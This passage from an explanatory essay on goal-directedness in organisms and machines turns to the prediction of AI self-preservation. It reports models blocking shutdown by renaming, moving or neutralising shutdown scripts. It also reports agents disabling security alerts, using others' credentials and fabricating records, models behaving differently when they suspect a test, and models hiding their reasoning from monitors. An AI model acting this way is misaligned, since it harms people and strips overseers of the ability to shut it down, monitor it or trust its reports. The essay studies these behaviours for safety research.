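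The researchers also used small classifiers to read information from the model's internal activity. They found a rough map that included the positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves broadly fitted it. Such evidence can help explain failures, because a move that looks mistaken to us may be sensible given an inaccurate map. But finding a map doesn't show that the agent has a goal of its own, and classifiers trained to detect goals directly have to learn from examples that someone has already labelled as goal-directed.

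### Five systems compared

The table applies the four tests to systems from earlier sections. Nobody has run every test on every system, so several entries are inferences from how the system works.

| System | Reaches the same end after a disturbance | Adapts if its actions have new consequences | Goal predicts better than chance | Goal predicts better than a simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, but only by moving one tap | No | Yes, almost perfectly | No, "open the tap when cold" does as well |
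| Gray–Scott spot | Yes, if conditions improve all the way there | Unclear | Yes, where its supply is uneven | No, growth at one edge and decay at the other explain its path |
| Bacterium (*E. coli*) | Yes, by a different path each time | Mostly no | Weakly for one run, strongly over many | Yes against random tumbling, no against its receptor feedback |
| Sorting array | Yes, unless frozen numbers block it | No | Yes | No, the swapping rules explain the order |
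| Language-model agent | Yes, on altered grids | Often, if its input describes the change | Yes, but less on hard grids | Varies with the behaviour |

The spot's result is unclear because it makes no separate decision that we can observe. If its supply began to slow the reaction, the spot would stop moving towards the supply. We could call that adapting, or we could say that the spot is still following the same rule, growing wherever the reaction dominates. *E. coli* mostly fails the test because its receptors are fixed. Adler's experiments showed that it swims towards some chemicals it can hardly use.

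A system with a "no" in the last column may still have a goal. Every system here works by some mechanism, and anyone who understood it completely could predict the system's behavior without referring to goals. The bacterium's feedback loop is simple enough that we can describe it instead of saying that the bacterium wants sugar. In principle, someone could also predict everything a language model does from its calculations, but nobody can follow billions of them by hand, so a description in terms of goals may be the best available.

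The test that changes the consequences gives the most surprising ranking, placing a language-model agent ahead of a living cell, although the cell has a far greater stake in what happens to it. The cell does better if we include the process that made each system, since natural selection would eventually change its receptors. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

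### How much depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

Some of their examples are weaker objections than they appear. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze that contains none, so purposeful searching and random wandering have the same outcome. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If we value only the final outcome, the measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose gives every mouse a score of zero in both cases. That is reasonable if the score represents evidence of a goal, because these mazes cannot provide any.

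The stronger objection is that the same behaviour can fit both narrow and broad descriptions of a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a wide margin. In the experiment with the enlarged target, an agent rewarded for reaching any of several squares always went to the nearest ones, so a goal that included only those squares fitted its behaviour better than its actual goal did.

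Further experiments can rule out some of these descriptions. If the mouse ignores cheese after a meal, hunger is a better explanation than a fixed desire for cheese. But there are always more distinctions to test, and the problem becomes much harder when agents respond to one another. With two mice, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

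*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) extends this argument from goals to agency as a whole. Before we can call something an agent, we have to choose its boundary, which variables count as causes, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system.

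The objection is right that whether the thermostat has a goal depends on whether we count its designers as part of the system. But once we have drawn that boundary, the result of the experiment doesn't depend on our interpretation. If we leave the designers out, the thermostat won't adapt to being connected to a cooler, however we look at it. Anyone who reports that a system has a goal should therefore also report the choices behind the claim, including where they drew the boundary.

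### The dispute over biological agency

Biologists disagree about whether agency explains anything, even in living things. Some attribute a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity to every organism, with or without a nervous system. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne reject this view in *Biological agency: a concept without a research program* (2025). They argue that feedback mechanisms at several scales, which evolve through natural selection, explain the same behaviour better.

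The critics argue that if "agency" means only that organisms adjust their behaviour to circumstances, biologists already knew that and have other words for it. If it means something more, they say, it resembles the "vital force" of the eighteenth century, which named the difference between living and dead matter without explaining it. Appeals to agency also risk being circular, since saying that a hare escaped a fox through its agency adds nothing to saying that it escaped.

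The biologist Sonia Sultan, one of several defenders who reply in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, says that the critics have misunderstood the proposal, which involves neither conscious desire nor anything beyond physical processes. Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh argued in 2022 that explanations centred on genes leave gaps, such as how new traits originate. They define agency as a system's capacity to contribute to its own persistence by regulating itself in response to the conditions it meets.

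Supporters of a general theory of agency can also point to cases in which behaviour changes the course of evolution. If some animals start eating a new plant, selection will begin to favour teeth and digestion that suit it, though no gene made them try the plant. Biologists call this effect behavioural drive. It is awkward evidence for either side, because it shows that organisms' behaviour can shape their evolution, but biologists have long studied it without a general theory of agency.

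The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell defends the idea but accepts that it needs a proper theory before it can support a research programme. That theory would have to explain how organisms arrive at their goals, how their cells or nerves represent those goals, and how to measure different kinds of agency.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, try to supply one. They point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all keep a steady state, so steadiness cannot be what makes something an agent. They then separate four properties that other writers often run together:

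- **Autonomy:** the system rebuilds the structures that keep its own processes going, such as enzymes and membranes.
- **Goal-directedness:** its activity tends to keep it viable.
- **Agency:** it anticipates possible futures and changes how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly.
- **Open-endedness:** it can change what counts as staying viable, for example by developing new ways to sense and act.

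These definitions are stricter than those most writers use. By these definitions, a chemical spot would not be an agent, because it responds only to present conditions. López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose signs of each property that experimenters could look for, and describe the result as a falsifiable research programme. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) also proposes practical markers for goals, which it treats as a matter of degree.

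At present the critics have the stronger argument about research. The receptors, chemical memory and evolutionary history of *E. coli* explain how it finds sugar, and calling the cell an agent does not improve the prediction. To change this, defenders would need an experiment whose result their theory predicts and the usual account does not. Experimenters can at least change the consequences of an animal's actions and see whether it adopts a new target, as they would with the mouse. DiFrisco therefore overstates the case in telling Quanta Magazine that nobody can test whether organisms devise their own goals unless the organisms can report their mental states.

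### Whether a machine can have goals of its own

Part of the disagreement about machines is over what "agency" means. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people do when discussing human behaviour. Its own version, "functional agency", requires, among other things, that a system can choose actions towards an objective and represent how actions lead to outcomes. Many language-model agents could meet those conditions without having any stake in the outcome.

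Barandiaran and other enactivists, who hold that minds grow out of the activity by which living things maintain themselves, think an agent must have a stake in its own survival. In their view, the most basic agent is a protocell (a simple forerunner of the cell) that interacts with its surroundings to stay alive. A machine could in principle qualify, but it would have to make and maintain itself and be at risk of breaking down.

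The psychologist Peter J. Marshall made a similar argument in The Conversation in September 2026, according to the Romanian news site Digi24. He was responding partly to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had told The Economist that survival is the first thing practically any developing entity learns. Marshall argued that natural selection makes some traits more common over generations but does not give an individual rabbit an instruction to stay alive.

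Marshall's main point is that continuing to run differs from staying alive. A rabbit's gut absorbs the food that the rabbit uses to rebuild the gut's lining every few days. Staying alive is this activity rather than a result of it, and death ends it irreversibly. In the shutdown tests, by contrast, models renamed or moved the shutdown script, changed its permissions, or replaced it with something harmless. This let them continue their task, but it did not produce or repair anything that kept them running. People and machines outside the models did that work, and someone could have restarted the models after a shutdown.

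This is a good argument against inferring a will to live from a blocked shutdown. It does not show that the models lacked a goal, because a system can steer towards a state without depending on that state for its existence. Blocking a shutdown also counts as self-preservation in the broad sense, which does not require a system to be alive. Marshall accepts that such resistance could still be dangerous.

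Levin and others who study unconventional forms of intelligence reject a sharp boundary between systems with minds and systems without them. In their view, agency and cognition come in degrees and can appear in cells, tissues, robots and software. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which Levin co-wrote, describes this as an experimental approach. Researchers apply methods from cybernetics and behavioural science to an unfamiliar system and see whether the methods give any practical advantage.

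The approach has led researchers to test systems that a strict definition would have excluded, and the work on flatworms and frog faces shows that this can be productive. Opponents warn that a definition broad enough to cover any responsive system makes cognition trivial. Null models are the best protection against this, because without them almost any system will look a little intelligent by some measure.

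*Cognition spaces* also compares living and artificial systems on a three-dimensional map whose axes are agency, the complexity of a system's computations, and how strongly it interacts with other agents. Artificial systems cluster where computation is high and agency is low, and a large gap separates them from animals with similar computing ability. Solé and colleagues attribute the gap to how people build machines. Developers can copy, pause, reset and restart an AI system without any loss to it. They also choose its objectives, and its failures rarely have lasting consequences for it.

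Their formula for agency makes the reasoning explicit. Let *V* be a system's viability and *π* its policy, meaning the rule by which it chooses actions. *J* is the total viability that the system can expect over a period of time, and its agency is

*A* = |∂*J*/∂*π*|

Agency can be measured by how much a change in a system's choices would alter its chances of continuing. A character on Masumori and Ikegami's grid has high agency because its choices decide whether it reaches food before its energy runs out. The language model controlling the character keeps running whatever it chooses, so the model's agency is close to zero by this measure.

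The formula captures what the enactivists care about and allows for degrees of agency. Oddly, though, it would give a climber on a narrow ledge more agency than the same person at home in bed, because a wrong move on the ledge is more likely to be fatal. The result depends on a system's circumstances as well as the system itself. If a company gave the same model control of the servers it runs on, the model's choices would begin to affect whether it kept running, and its agency would rise without any change to its parameters. The researchers also chose the positions on the map by judgement, not measurement.

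## How far goal-like behaviour in advanced AI can be predicted

Before a company puts a model in charge of the servers the model runs on, it would want to know whether the model will use that control to keep itself running. The company could ask whether the model will do this at all, how often, or in which situations. Each question needs its own evidence, and the shutdown tests mostly help answer the first.

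### Sudden jumps in ability

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' results. They called these abilities emergent. In one of their examples, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition, but accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. If self-preservation emerged in this way, it could not be predicted from tests on today's models.

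Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method creates many of these jumps. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer hides most of a model's progress until the model is nearly perfect. If a task has *k* steps that must all be right, and the model gets each one right independently with probability *a*, its chance of success is *a*ᵏ.

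| Accuracy per step | Success on a ten-step task | Success on a fifty-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Accuracy per step improves gradually, but the improvement looks like a sudden new ability if only the right-hand column is recorded. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to scores that give partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the jumps they found involved two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

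The reply has held up for many tasks but not all. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction reached a certain quality, even when the score gave partial credit. Schaeffer and other colleagues found the same year that multiple-choice results are hard to forecast partly because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong answer. The dispute was not settled in 2026, but it had narrowed to which measurements forecasters can safely extrapolate to larger models.

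A smooth curve is useful only to someone who already knows what to measure. On the simulated beach, foraging inland arose more reliably in larger worlds, but someone who knew only that size mattered would not have known to look for foraging. A smooth improvement can also have abrupt consequences. If preventing a shutdown takes ten correct steps, a model's attempt becomes more than five times as likely to succeed when its accuracy per step rises from 80 to 95 per cent.

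### Capability and self-preservation

General ability is a poor predictor of whether a model would try. Migliarini and colleagues also recorded how each model in their role-reversal test scored on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Four scored above 85 per cent.

| Model | Science score | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Chat | 85.6% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 87.1% | 44.2% |
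| GPT-5.2-Chat | 90.3% | 61.3% |
| grok-4-fast, no reasoning | 85.7% | 77.7% |

The science scores are within five points of each other, but the highest self-preservation rate is nearly four times the lowest. Mistral-Nemo scored only 35.4 per cent on the science questions but had a self-preservation rate of 76.9 per cent. Across all 23 models, the correlation between the two measures is about −0.2, which could easily be chance in a group this small. Without the two weakest models, it is about +0.1.

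Earlier versions of a product don't help much to predict the rate in later ones either. It fell from 31.8 per cent for GPT-5-Chat to 20.3 per cent for GPT-5.1-Chat, then tripled for GPT-5.2-Chat. A single model's rate can also vary widely with its settings. Qwen3-8B scored 41.6 per cent when it reasoned before answering and 85.6 per cent when it did not. The stage of training may matter as well, as it seemed to in the OLMo-3 study.

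These figures do not support the idea that more capable models favour their own continuation more, or the idea that they favour it less, but they are not a strong test of either. Bostrom's argument concerns an agent's ability to work out what would help it reach its goals, and knowledge of science is only a rough proxy for that. The role-reversal test may also partly measure how readily a model argues for an assigned side. None of the 23 models is among the strongest of late 2026.

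### Behaviour too rare for a test to catch

Suppose a model resists shutdown once in every 100,000 uses. A developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no resistance, because 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.99. In a million uses, we should expect about ten cases. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case in advance, the developer would need to run about 300,000 tests.

An average rate of one in 100,000 can also arise in different ways. Every prompt might carry the same risk, or one prompt in 100,000 might trigger the behaviour every time. In the second case, repeating the same few prompts won't reveal the problem unless one of them is a trigger.

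*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from a small test. Instead of only recording whether the model misbehaved, as an ordinary test does, the method estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, which is how likely the prompt was to make the model misbehave. A prompt that got a safe answer might have had a 2 per cent chance of getting a bad one. Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and the highest probability in a sample tends to grow in a regular way as the sample gets bigger.

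They applied the method to self-preservation as follows:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. Each set a field of work, such as sales or medicine, and a personality.
2. The same model wrote questions with two possible answers, one of which would keep an AI system online. For example, a question might ask whether to make changes that would temporarily shut the system down.
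3. For each system prompt, the researchers measured the probability that the model would choose the self-preserving answer.
4. They took a small set of 100 to 1,000 system prompts, picked out the ten highest probabilities, and fitted a line to them.
5. They extended the line to sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts and compared the forecast with the model's actual answers.

If *p* is the highest probability we should expect among *n* prompts, the line is

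−ln *p* = *C* × *n*⁻ᵇ

where *C* and *b* are constants that come from the fit. It is a straight line when both sides are plotted on logarithmic scales.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing the behaviour and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance. If *p* is the riskiest prompt's chance, −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. The method assumes it will fall by another third each time the number of prompts increases tenfold.

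| Number of prompts | −ln *p* | Chance for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% |

A forecaster who looked only at the tenfold growth, and assumed the chance would keep multiplying by ten at each step, would predict an impossible 1,000 per cent chance for a million prompts.

The researchers tested this on self-preservation, power-seeking and attempts by a model to copy itself or important information elsewhere. On average, the forecast of the highest probability was wrong by 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the whole sample. Developers most need a forecast when no prompt in the small set has reached a probability of 0.5. In those cases the advantage was smaller, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

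Jones and colleagues also forecast what share of prompts would make the model more likely than not to choose the misaligned answer. Their method was typically off by a factor of about 11, and the simpler method by a factor of more than 10,000. An 11-fold error is large, but a forecast with that error can still distinguish a behaviour triggered by one prompt in a thousand from one triggered by one in a million.

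The forecast depends on only ten prompts, so another sample of the same size could give a noticeably different one. Averaging the forecasts from many samples halved the error in the estimated share of prompts, but a developer with many samples could have run a larger test instead. The researchers checked forecasts for sets up to 1,000 times the size of the original sample, far short of the billions of queries that models handle in use. A model's choice between two written answers may also be a poor predictor of what it does with real tools.

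Developers can also search for rare behaviour deliberately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes "auditor" agents that alter a task, watch how a model responds and adapt their next attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and making up replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs. As Jones and colleagues point out, it may find cases so rare that they would never occur in use, and it may miss others that arise in situations the search didn't cover.

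### Whether training carries over

Forecasting a model's behaviour from a sample works only if the model gets the same kinds of prompts in use as in testing. But developers want good behaviour learned in one situation to carry over to untested ones.

Training sometimes changes a model's behaviour in situations unlike the training examples. *Teaching Claude why* (Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) describes training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. A forecaster could not have distinguished these outcomes from the test score alone.

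Migliarini and colleagues similarly ask developers not to train models on their benchmark, because doing so would hide the bias without removing its cause.

By December 2026 Anthropic's experience was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often carries over poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier result, because some kinds of training can carry over even if most do not, but developers can't assume that a particular kind will work until they have tested it. Lindsey lists predicting the effects of training among the problems the team's research needs to help solve.

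A model's behaviour is easier to predict from one test to a similar one. Migliarini and colleagues report a correlation of 0.76 between six models' rates in the role-reversal test and in its security-risk version. With only six models, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to nearly perfect. The two tests are also much more similar to each other than either is to real work.

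Real work also produces situations that test designers are unlikely to think of. OpenAI reports that a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. Someone who saw only the disabled alerts could reasonably suspect that the agent was avoiding oversight. The episode did not involve shutdown or replacement, so a forecast based on shutdown tests would not have covered it.

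### When a model suspects a test

A test can also fail to predict a model's later behaviour because the model recognises that it is being tested. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its tests of new models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation.

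A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave as it would anywhere else. But if suspicion does change its behaviour, a large test can provide as little evidence as a very small one. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests, the model suspects a test in 960 of them, and it never misbehaves. If suspicion makes no difference, the true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3 per cent. If suspicion makes the model behave well, only the other 40 runs are evidence about ordinary use, and no failures in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent. Those 40 runs may also be unusual, for example because they contained the simplest tasks.

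More tests of the same kind would not solve this problem. Jones and colleagues' method would extrapolate accurately from them, but it would predict only how the model behaves when it detects a likely test.

So we need to know how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, and in which direction. Anthropic has measured part of this. Investigators reviewed transcripts of automated audits using tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, and three earlier models did so in 32 to 36 per cent. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company gave little or no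 estimate of how the choices changed. The objection is fair, because a model could get the same score whether it became more careful or more reckless.

It is also unclear why newer models have improved. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5, an earlier model, was the most aggressive they tested, but they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised the tests. An improvement from training should last in ordinary use, but some or all of it could disappear if the models merely recognised the tests.

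In one comparison by OpenAI, models that reason a great deal about what a test is looking for heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. We might instead expect models to behave better when they think someone is testing them. One possible reason for the result is that a model which takes a warning for part of a puzzle may think the evaluator wants it to find a way round. OpenAI says only that the model's idea of the test's purpose can help explain the difference.

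In the same comparison, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore rank two models correctly and still give the wrong rate for both. Such a test is useful to a developer choosing which model to release, but much less useful for deciding whether either model is safe enough.

Bad behaviour in a test still counts if the model thought the situation was artificial. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in July 2026 in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results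 in models from other companies. They recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model that can wrongly decide that real people are simulated may do the same in ordinary use.

Testers can respond by making their tests more realistic. AISI built a tool that imitates the working environment of a coding agent inside an AI company, and models much less often considered that they might be in a test than they did with the standard version. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them from the same point. For tasks that involve tools, another model invents the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal the test. Better models notice more of these inconsistencies, so newer models may recognise a test that earlier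 ones did not.

It is also getting harder to tell whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. The easiest method is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts, but Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model that can do this might also recognise a test without mentioning it. In May 2026 AISI predicted that the foundations of such oversight were likely to weaken unless developers intervened. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked several of these foundations in new models over the following months and found that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.
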